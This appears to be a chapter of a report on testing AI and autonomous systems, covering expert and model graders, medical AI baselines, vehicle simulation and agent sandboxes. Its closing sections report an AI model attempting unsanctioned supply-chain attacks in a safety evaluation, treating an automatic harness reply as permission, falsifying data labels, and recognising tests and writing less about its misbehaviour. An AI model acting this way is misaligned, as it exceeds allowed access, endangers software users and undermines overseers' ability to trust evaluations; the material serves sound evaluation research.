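The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also acknowledge that members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The verdicts still look sound, because AI reviewers with no human paper to defend raised many of the same objections, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection.

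But two papers are weak evidence of how often agents fail at research. If they were a random sample, two failures in two attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, by the calculation for runs of identical results. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one question, had similar faults, but the experiment didn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Human performance as a pass mark

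For licensed activities, the Bureau of Indian Standards text sets the condition that an AI system do no worse than a human, but it doesn't specify which human. The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by drunk drivers, so a self-driving car could beat that average and still be worse than a sober driver. A chatbot that does as well as a newly qualified doctor may be a poor substitute for a specialist but a great help to someone who can't see any doctor.

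Google's AMIE is an AI system that conducts medical consultations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors played patients in blinded consultations with AMIE and with primary care doctors. Specialist physicians rated AMIE significantly better than the doctors on 28 of 32 scales, and the actors did so on 24 of 26. A rater who likes a consultation will tend to score it well on every scale, so these aren't 28 and 24 separate findings.

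AMIE and the doctors communicated with the actors by text chat, which is normal for a language model but not for most doctors. A pilot study in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) suggests that text can put doctors at a considerable disadvantage. At taking a patient's history, doctors scored 57.5% by text and 77.5% by voice, while AMIE scored 78.3% both ways. Letting the doctors talk therefore cut AMIE's lead from 21 points to less than 1. AMIE still led by 10 points in clinical reasoning, so the medium doesn't explain everything. The pilot was small, so its error margins are wide, and an automatic grader produced the scores. Neither study shows what happens when real patients use such a system; that requires a field trial.

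A fair comparison also gives the human experts and the AI system the time and tools they would have at work. A doctor who is allowed to look up drug interactions is harder to outperform than one working from memory.

A small group of people gives an imprecise baseline for human performance. If five doctors average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 points between them, the 95% confidence interval for the average score of all doctors runs from 58% to 82%. A chatbot that scores 80% may therefore be no better than the average doctor.

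Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers who compare a model with people should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models with the standard and found that many of these details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all the reports. Without such details, readers told that a model "beats experts" can't tell how many people it was compared with, how skilled they were or whether they worked under good conditions.

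### Non-inferiority margins

No sample can prove that a chatbot is exactly as good as doctors. Investigators can instead use a non-inferiority test, a common design in drug trials, to check whether a new treatment is worse than the comparison treatment by more than a margin set in advance. The new treatment passes only if every value in the confidence interval for the difference is better than that margin.

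Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and doctors give acceptable advice in 90% of 500 cases and the chatbot in 89% of another 500. The difference, chatbot minus doctors, is −1 point, with a 95% interval from −4.8 to +2.8. The chatbot passes because the lower end of the interval is above −5.

With 200 cases each and the same percentages, the interval runs from −7.0 to +5.0. The chatbot now fails to show non-inferiority, because it could be 7 points worse than the doctors. A conventional test would still find "no significant difference", which a careless reader might take to mean that the two are equally good. Using fewer cases makes that finding more likely, even though it makes non-inferiority harder to show.

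Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable, a judgment that statistics can't settle. At 100,000 questions a day, a margin of 5 percentage points allows up to 5,000 more unacceptable answers than doctors would give. That might be tolerable for advice about colds but not for chest pain, so a hospital may need separate margins for different complaints.

Each new version should also be compared with the original human baseline. If a company tests each version only against the previous one, three versions in a row could each pass despite being almost 5 points worse, leaving the product almost 15 points worse than the first version.

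### Language models as graders

Expert review is slow. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour on average, so 1,980 judgements take about a year of full-time work for every model tested. Review can also use up much of the time that AI saves. A GDPval task took professionals 404 minutes on average, and checking a model's version took 109. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a professional, but won only 39% of the comparisons. If a professional checks GPT-5's work and redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the average is

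4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI.

Developers often use language models as graders. The usual check is to measure how often the grader agrees with experts on the same answers, then compare that rate with how often two experts agree. On Scale AI's benchmark, the model o4-mini agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, and two experts agreed 79.6% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found 66% agreement between their grader and experts, and 71% between experts.

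A 5-point gap in agreement can correspond to a larger gap in accuracy. Suppose every GDPval comparison had one right verdict, with no ties, and all graders erred independently. Two experts who agree 71% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71. A grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time would be right only about 75% of the time. Even a perfect grader would agree with a single expert only 82% of the time. A majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, so developers should compare the grader with the majority verdict of a panel, not with one expert.

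High agreement with experts doesn't show that a model grades well if both make the same mistakes. For example, both may give a high score to a confident answer that states the wrong dose, and their agreement makes the model look like a better grader than it is.

Model graders also have biases. GDPval's automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less closely with experts when it graded the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. A grader may also favour the answer it reads first. Testers can check for this with a metamorphic relation, which requires that the winner stay the same when the order of two answers is swapped.

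Some graders are too lenient. One of the AI reviewing tools that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight. The agents' own AI reviewer was stricter and never accepted a draft, but it mostly chose "weak reject" for work that the human experts rejected more firmly. A grader needs to be tested on both good and bad work, but both papers here were bad, so nobody can say whether this reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

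Developers can combine the speed of a model with the judgement of experts. Suppose a model grades 10,000 of the chatbot's answers and rejects 5%. Doctors then check 200 of the accepted answers, chosen at random, and find 8 unacceptable (4%). They also check 200 of the rejected ones and confirm 120 (60%). The estimated share of unacceptable answers is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 60% = 6.8%

The 95% interval is roughly 4% to 9%. Doctors have read only 400 answers, and the result now depends on their judgment being right rather than the grader's. The team has to repeat the check whenever the chatbot or the grader changes.

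### When the experts can't tell

Mistakes in fluent text are hard to catch because reviewers often treat good writing as a sign of care. That works fairly well for human authors, who seldom write a polished report about something they don't understand, but language models can easily produce one. Reviewers also have limited time, and NeurIPS doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line of a paper. In a clinic that tried AMIE before urgent care appointments, doctors reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had no chance to read its transcript or summary beforehand, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). A hospital can help reviewers catch mistakes by asking them to check specific facts, such as each drug and dose, before they give an overall rating.

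More careful review doesn't help if the system detects something that every reviewer misses. Suppose a model finds a tumour in a scan that a panel of three radiologists considers clear. The panel would count this as an error, so it may underrate the model more as the model improves. The radiologists could also make the reverse mistake, by deferring to a model with a good record when it is wrong.

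In this case, a biopsy or a scan a year later may show who was right, so testers can use that result in place of the panel's judgment. Testers can also use cases where they already know the answer, as when an actor plays a patient with a scripted condition. Experts may be able to check each step of a long argument even if none of them could have found it, and a program alone can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. None of these methods works well for a question such as whether a new economic policy is wise, because the outcome takes years and has many causes, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Experts can still find errors in a model's answer to such a question, but finding none is weak evidence that the answer is right.

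## Simulation and laboratory tests of vehicles and robots

Judging whether a car stopped in time is usually much easier than judging a chatbot's advice. Getting enough dangerous situations to test the car is harder, because they are rare in ordinary traffic and engineers can't endanger people to stage them. Engineers instead create these situations in software, in a laboratory, or with dummies on a closed track.

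### A virtual test of the braking system

Engineers turn the braking system's operating domain into scenarios, descriptions of traffic situations written at four levels of detail. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists these levels as functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". An abstract scenario expresses the same thing in a language a program can process. A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a car travelling at 30 to 60 km/h and a pedestrian 10 to 40 metres ahead. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, so a computer can run it.

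The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), divide scenarios into normal traffic, critical situations (such as low sun shining into a camera) and failures of the vehicle's parts. Under the rules, manufacturers shouldn't limit critical situations to values someone has already recorded.

The simulator needs models of the car's sensors, its response to the brakes and the movement of other road users. The sensor model turns the virtual scene into camera images and radar signals. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and freezes. Many times a second, the simulator generates an image, passes it to the neural network, reads the brake command and updates the car's position. If the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and slow the car at 6 m/s², it stops in 19 metres. On a wet road, at 4 m/s²,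 it needs 27 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h. The car must slow at about 4.3 m/s² or more to stop in time, so a modest error in the modelled grip of the tyres can turn a failure into a pass.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a pass. "No collision" is too lenient, since a car that misses a child by a centimetre has not behaved safely. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, but its sides are only 0.95 metres away. The car therefore fails if the pedestrian is 2.4 metres to the side of its centre, even though the gap between them is well over a metre, but passes if the pedestrian is 2.6 metres in front, where the gap is half a metre or less.

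The share of failed runs isn't a failure rate, because engineers deliberately run far more dangerous scenarios than drivers meet. To get a rate, they multiply the share of failures in each scenario by how often that scenario occurs on the road. Here is an invented example:

| Scenario | Encounters per million km | Runs that fail | Expected failures per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in full view, dry road | 2,000 | 0.001% | 0.02 |
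| Pedestrian from behind a van, dry road | 100 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| Pedestrian from behind a van, wet road at night | 10 | 8% | 0.80 |

Wet-night encounters, the rarest scenario, contribute most of the total of 1.32. If they are twice as common as the engineers believe, the total rises to 2.12, even though the car is the same. A good simulator can't correct a wrong estimate of how often each scenario occurs on the road.

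### Software and hardware in the loop

In a software-in-the-loop test, the braking software runs on an ordinary computer and the simulator supplies everything else. Engineers can run thousands of copies of the test at once. But an ordinary computer handles data differently from the unit in the car, so the test can miss some faults. One example is a fault that makes images reach the network half a second late, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

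A hardware-in-the-loop test can reveal the delay. The final control unit runs the final software on a bench, while a simulator sends it signals like those from the car's sensors and reads the commands it sends to the brakes. Engineers can do this long before they have a complete car. The simulation has to run in real time to match the control unit, so each bench covers far fewer scenarios than a room full of computers.

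In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a whole car drives on a test bed or track among virtual traffic. The brakes, tyres and weight are real, so engineers don't have to rely on a model of them.

The European Commission also distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, engineers play back a recording, and the recorded traffic carries on regardless of what the braking system does. They can check whether the system signalled for braking in time, but not whether the driver behind would have run into the car. In a closed-loop test, the other road users react, so the result depends on how well the engineers have modelled human reactions.

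### Searching for rare failures

Suppose the braking system fails in one pedestrian encounter in a million. If engineers simulate n encounters at random and the true failure rate is r, the relative standard error of their estimate is

√((1 − r)/(nr)) ≈ 1/√(nr)

For a relative error of 10%, the engineers need about 100 failures (nr = 100), which requires 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, the runs take 32 years on one computer or 12 days on 1,000, and the engineers have to repeat them whenever they retrain the network.

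Importance sampling reduces the work by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes. A failure in a situation that the simulation has made 5,000 times more common counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

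For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out very late in one encounter in 10,000, and the braking system fails in 1% of those encounters and in no others. Its failure rate is then one in a million. The engineers simulate a late step-out in half of their runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs they can expect 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. The relative error is again 10%, but the test takes 5,000 times fewer runs.

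This method works only if the engineers know roughly where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails whenever the sun shines straight into the camera, which happens in another one in a million encounters. The true failure rate is now two in a million. If the simulation never includes low sun, the estimate stays at one in a million and its calculated error stays at 10%, because both are based only on the runs that took place.

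As a precaution, the engineers can draw a tenth of the runs from ordinary traffic, so that no weight exceeds 10. The estimate is then correct on average, but a set of 20,000 runs has only a 0.2% chance of including low sun, so nearly every set would still miss the fault. A set that included the fault would give an estimate of about 500 in a million, which is far too high.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated drivers who behave like those in traffic recordings, except that at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of that move, which it learns to do by trial and error. Most moments in traffic have no bearing on a crash, so in one experiment Feng and colleagues discarded 99.3% of the time steps and trained the network only on the rest.

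They compared how many tests each kind of traffic needs for an estimate with a margin of 30% either side.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
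| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On both tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The speed-ups there are the most impressive but also the hardest to check, because nobody can drive a real car through 25 million ordinary tests for comparison. For the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues made this comparison in simulation. They ran about 234 million ordinary tests and found that the weighted crash rates agreed with them.

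One of their experiments shows why the check is needed. When they trained the simulated drivers differently, crashes became much more frequent as training went on, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. The drivers had presumably become very good at causing some kinds of crash and neglected others. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles and left weather to later work, so their search would not have found the low-sun failure.

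### Measuring the simulation gap

All these estimates describe a simulated car or simulated traffic. The difference between a system's results in simulation and in reality is the simulation gap, and engineers can measure it by running the same tests in both.

Fremont and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's driving software, first in simulation and then at a test site in California. They built a detailed digital copy of part of the site from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far he walked before hesitating and how long he stood still. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. They repeated seven of the simulated cases at the test site, using a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian.

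| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation was clearly useful for choosing what to test. Assuming the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the simulation had no predictive value. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, but that figure comes from eight runs, so its 95% interval is roughly 31% to 86%.

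Individual results matched much less well. In one case the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, while the real car came within 1.94 metres on one run. In another, the simulated distance was 4.78 metres, while the distances in five track runs ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Part of this variation arose because the platform had no suitable automatic trigger, so somebody had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand.

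To separate the causes of the differences between simulation and track, Fremont and colleagues measured what had happened in four track runs and simulated each run five more times. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulator was deterministic, but the five repeats still differed from one another, so some of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Averaged over the whole path, the gap between simulation and track was still several times larger than the gap between repeats.

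Apollo's records suggest three causes for the six unsafe track runs. In four runs, the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead of him. In another, it wrongly predicted that he would walk around the car. In the only collision, it failed to detect him for at least a second. Many simulators save computing time by giving the driving software the exact position of every pedestrian, and such a simulator could not have reproduced that detection failure.

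The experiment used software from January 2019, so its percentages indicate little about current cars or simulators. The procedure is still good, though few teams would have the staff and time to repeat it for every scenario. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs.

### Robots that handle objects

Testing a real robot arm is slow because somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for robots that pick up and move things. Its developers ran the same control programs in simulation and on two kinds of real robot, over about 1,500 episodes. Success in simulation correlated strongly with success in reality. The simulation also reflected how sensitive the programs were to changes in their surroundings.

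A strong correlation between simulated and real success rates is enough for choosing between control programs, but not for judging whether a program meets a required success rate. Suppose three programs succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on the real robot, and 50%, 60% and 70% in simulation. The correlation is perfect, but a buyer who requires 70% and relies on the simulation would accept a robot that fails 40% of the time. Developers could fit a line to the paired results and use it to correct a new program's simulated score, as long as that program resembles the ones used for the fit.

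Simulated and real results also tend to correlate better when the programs being compared differ greatly. A simulator that reliably separates a program with 20% success from one with 60% may be useless for deciding whether last week's update raised success from 60% to 63%. Development teams most often face this second kind of decision.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

Engineers write most simulators by hand, including rules for how light reflects and how pedestrians walk. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings. It takes a car's sensor data so far and the car's next action, and generates the sensor data that would follow. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind have both built learned simulators. These simulators can produce realistic scenes without anyone modelling each object, but nobody can inspect their rules of physics,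 because those rules exist only in the network's weights.

One way to validate a learned simulator is to hold back some recordings, give it the first second of each, and compare what it generates with what happened. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or cross, so a single mismatch isn't an error. But if 30% of the pedestrians in 1,000 recordings crossed, about 30% of the simulated pedestrians should too.

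This comparison cannot show whether the simulator correctly predicts what would have happened if the car had braked later or harder, which engineers need to know to test a new braking system. Each recording shows only what happened after the driver braked at one particular moment. If most of the training recordings come from dry roads, the simulated car may take 16 metres to brake from 50 km/h on a wet road where a real one takes 24, even though the video looks convincing. Engineers can look for such errors by braking a real car at several different moments on a track and checking that the simulator reproduces each result.

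Metamorphic relations also help test learned simulators. A simulator is faulty if harder braking ever lengthens the stopping distance, or if a pedestrian who passes behind a van never comes out the other side.

Simulated crashes are the hardest events to validate because recordings contain so few real ones, so the simulator is likely to be least accurate in the situations testers care about most. If the company also trained its driving network on these recordings, both may lack the same things, such as people in wheelchairs. The simulator would then rarely generate the pedestrians whom the driving network fails to recognise. Recordings from another city or another company's cars would reduce this risk.

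Learned simulators often produce a different sequence of events each time they run. For any simulation model with random results, the European Commission requires manufacturers to measure how much the results vary and to be able to repeat a run exactly. Without exact repeats, an engineer who sees a collision can't tell whether a later software change fixed the problem or the simulator just produced an easier scene.

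### Climatic chambers and test tracks

Laboratory tests replace part of the simulation with real physical conditions. In a climatic chamber, engineers vary the temperature and humidity around the camera and control unit. A vibration table shakes the equipment as a rough road would, and shock tests imitate potholes. LNE, the French national metrology laboratory, evaluates AI systems as well as conventional products.

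When engineers test a camera in the cold, they have to measure how well the network recognises objects as well as check that the equipment works. At −15 °C, a camera can keep delivering images while frost on the lens makes the network miss one pedestrian in 20. If vibration turns the camera sideways by even one degree, an object 25 metres away appears 44 centimetres from its true position, which can make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the road. The European Commission requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to state any installation tolerances that are critical to performance, such as the angle of a sensor.

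These tests find a system's operating limits, such as the temperature range within which it meets its specification. They usually change one or two conditions at a time, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Five temperatures, five levels of vibration, five levels of light and four levels of rain make 500 combinations. A system that passes separate tests in the cold and in the dark may still fail when it is both cold and dark.

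On a test track, engineers check the whole car. The EU's minimum list of tests for driverless vehicles includes a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, where these are relevant to the vehicle's operating domain. It also includes a false-alarm test, in which the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. A braking system that drivers switch off because it brakes for steel plates would probably fail such a test.

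A track test can't include situations that nobody thought to list, such as a person carrying a large mirror across the road. Publishing the list also lets manufacturers tune their cars to it, much as developers tune language models to popular benchmarks. The dummies are made to look like people to cameras, radar and lidar, but a network trained on too many track recordings could learn to recognise the moving platform underneath.

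Testers can check whether a system was tuned to the test by changing the protocol slightly. If a car brakes in good time for a dummy moving at 5 km/h but much later for one moving at 6.5 km/h, the manufacturer has probably tuned the system to the test. EU approval authorities can make such changes because they choose the combinations of test parameters and can add scenarios from the vehicle's operating domain.

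### What regulators require

Before a driverless vehicle can be approved in the EU, the approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Manufacturers may use simulation for much of the remaining evidence if they show that it is credible. The European Commission bases credibility on what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating domain.

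The manufacturer has to check the simulation code for errors, estimate numerical errors such as rounding, and identify which inputs affect the results most. It then compares simulated values with measured ones, such as speeds or the moment when braking begins. Finally, it estimates how uncertain the results are and adds a safety margin where necessary. In the example of the pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the car must decelerate by at least 4.3 m/s² to stop in time. If the manufacturer knows only that the car achieves between 4 and 5 m/s² on a wet road, the simulation can't show that it will.

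The regulation doesn't set a figure for how closely simulation must match reality. The manufacturer proposes a tolerance and justifies it, and the authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests. This is reasonable up to a point, since a parking system and a motorway lorry don't need the same accuracy, but it depends heavily on the authority's expertise. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation performs the same way in others, although no finite set of comparisons can guarantee this.

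The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds requirements for cars that park themselves, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for this use. The cars may not exceed 30 km/h. In one test, they must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in places such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The test's difficulty therefore depends partly on what the manufacturer declares, though the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios.

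The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. One of the two texts is UN Regulation No. 185 on vehicle approval, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect through each participating country's own regulatory process, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

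The proposed Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests and to present a safety case. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would also make them document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The effect of these requirements will depend largely on how strictly authorities apply them. Draft guidance on interpreting both texts was due to go before a UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

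## Simulated computers and users for testing software agents

A software agent acts through tools such as a web browser, a shop's order system or a command line. It can do real damage, so developers first test it in a simulation of its working environment. The agent runs in a sandbox, a computer that testers isolate from their other systems and can reset after every run. Imitation services with invented data replace the real shop or bank, and a second language model often plays the user. When the run ends, a grader, usually a program, checks what the agent changed.

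### A customer-service test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind for customer-service agents. It simulates a shop with 500 invented customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy, and tools for looking up and changing orders. In one task, the model that plays the customer is told to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent can't see these instructions and has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

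After the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final version, which the test's makers prepared in advance. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can word its replies as it likes and look up as many orders as it needs, but the only change it may make is the return of the bottle.

This grading works only if each task has a single correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined those that rarely or never succeeded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the database check as well suited to reliability testing because it needs no subjective judgement.

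The check can still pass bad work. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database correct. If the agent should refuse a request, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing would match it. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the ToolSandbox test checks intermediate steps and forbidden events as well as the final result, and the AppWorld test checks for unintended changes.

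### Running the same task again

Because an agent's results vary from run to run, Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

C(c, k)/C(n, k)

If an agent completes a task in 6 of 8 runs, pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed, is 15/28, or 54%. Programmers often use a more generous measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For k = 2, it is 27/28, or 96%. That measure is reasonable when somebody can test several drafts of a program and keep one that works, but a shop can't process a customer's return several times and keep the best result.

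GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%. Pass^8 would be 2% (0.61⁸) if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others. The actual figure is in between, so the model was dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others, and one successful demonstration was weak evidence that the next attempt would succeed. The expected share of customers let down is still 39%, not 75%, because each customer gets only one run.

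### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Part of the variation between runs comes from the simulated customer, which words the request differently each time and may leave something out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

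People then played the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on five earlier runs with a simulated customer.

| Tasks | Success with simulated customer | Success with people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth level | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The averages look close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. Some of the difference at the hardest level is probably chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time. With only three tasks per level, the other differences are uncertain too.

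The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A test whose simulated customers all write much alike could not have revealed this difference. The simulated customers were more polite than people and asked more questions.

Newer tests give the simulated user more to do. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which includes a telecoms support task where the user as well as the agent can operate tools, much as a real customer might change a phone setting while the agent gives advice.

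### What a 29.2% rate of harmful actions predicts

Testers also use simulations to find out whether an agent does things nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this with GPT-6 Astra before its release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The agent had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available. AISI checked whether it would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means trying to put malicious code into software that other people use.

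AISI tested OpenAI's models in 100 scenarios with simulated targets, running each scenario five times. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented the response to every command. AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage of a supply chain attack, trying to deliver malicious code, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never reached that stage, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

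The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be chance. Five runs of the same scenario aren't independent, but even if each set of five counts as a single result, the 95% intervals are roughly 21% to 39% for Astra and 3% to 13% for Sol.

The rate applies only to these scenarios, which AISI designed to provoke the behaviour. The rate in actual use also depends on how often such situations arise, as with the scenarios in a car simulator. If one session in 100,000 resembled these scenarios and the same rate applied, there would be about three attacks per million sessions. The filters would probably block many of them.

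Small details of the test also affected the results. When AISI added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. A human operator might have refused, but the harness always replied with an automatic message telling Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs.

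Other tests rank the two models in the opposite order, including three in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests. One of the three comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

| Harmful behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attack on a planted decoy during very hard cyber tasks (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
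| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| False data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |

Astra looks more dangerous than the other model in the first row and less dangerous in the rest. These results are compatible because a model can avoid one kind of forbidden action and still take another. OpenAI accepts that finding no attacks on its decoys doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit.

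### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens a test's validity because the model may behave differently in real use. During a test, it may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it believes that nothing around it is real. Souly and colleagues think the belief that nothing was real may have caused some of Astra's attacks. That would make the 29.2% weaker evidence about real use, but it wouldn't make the behaviour safe. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

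Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by showing it records of tests and of real use and asking which is which. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) takes this approach but stresses that being able to tell them apart is different from being inclined to think about the difference and act on it. It cites an earlier benchmark in which the best of nine models scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score on records of agents at work was 0.95.

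A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can look for a difference between test prompts and real ones without relying on the model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate the two in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that it affects the model's behavior.

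To check whether a model suspects it is being tested, developers most often search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Because of these remarks and the short time it had for testing, Apollo Research doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

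A search of a model's written reasoning misses any awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, so a lower figure for a future model might only mean that it writes less about tests.

### More realistic tests

Developers try to make tests harder to recognise. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the invented responses. Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model tools for details it often got wrong, and let it go back and correct a response Astra had questioned.

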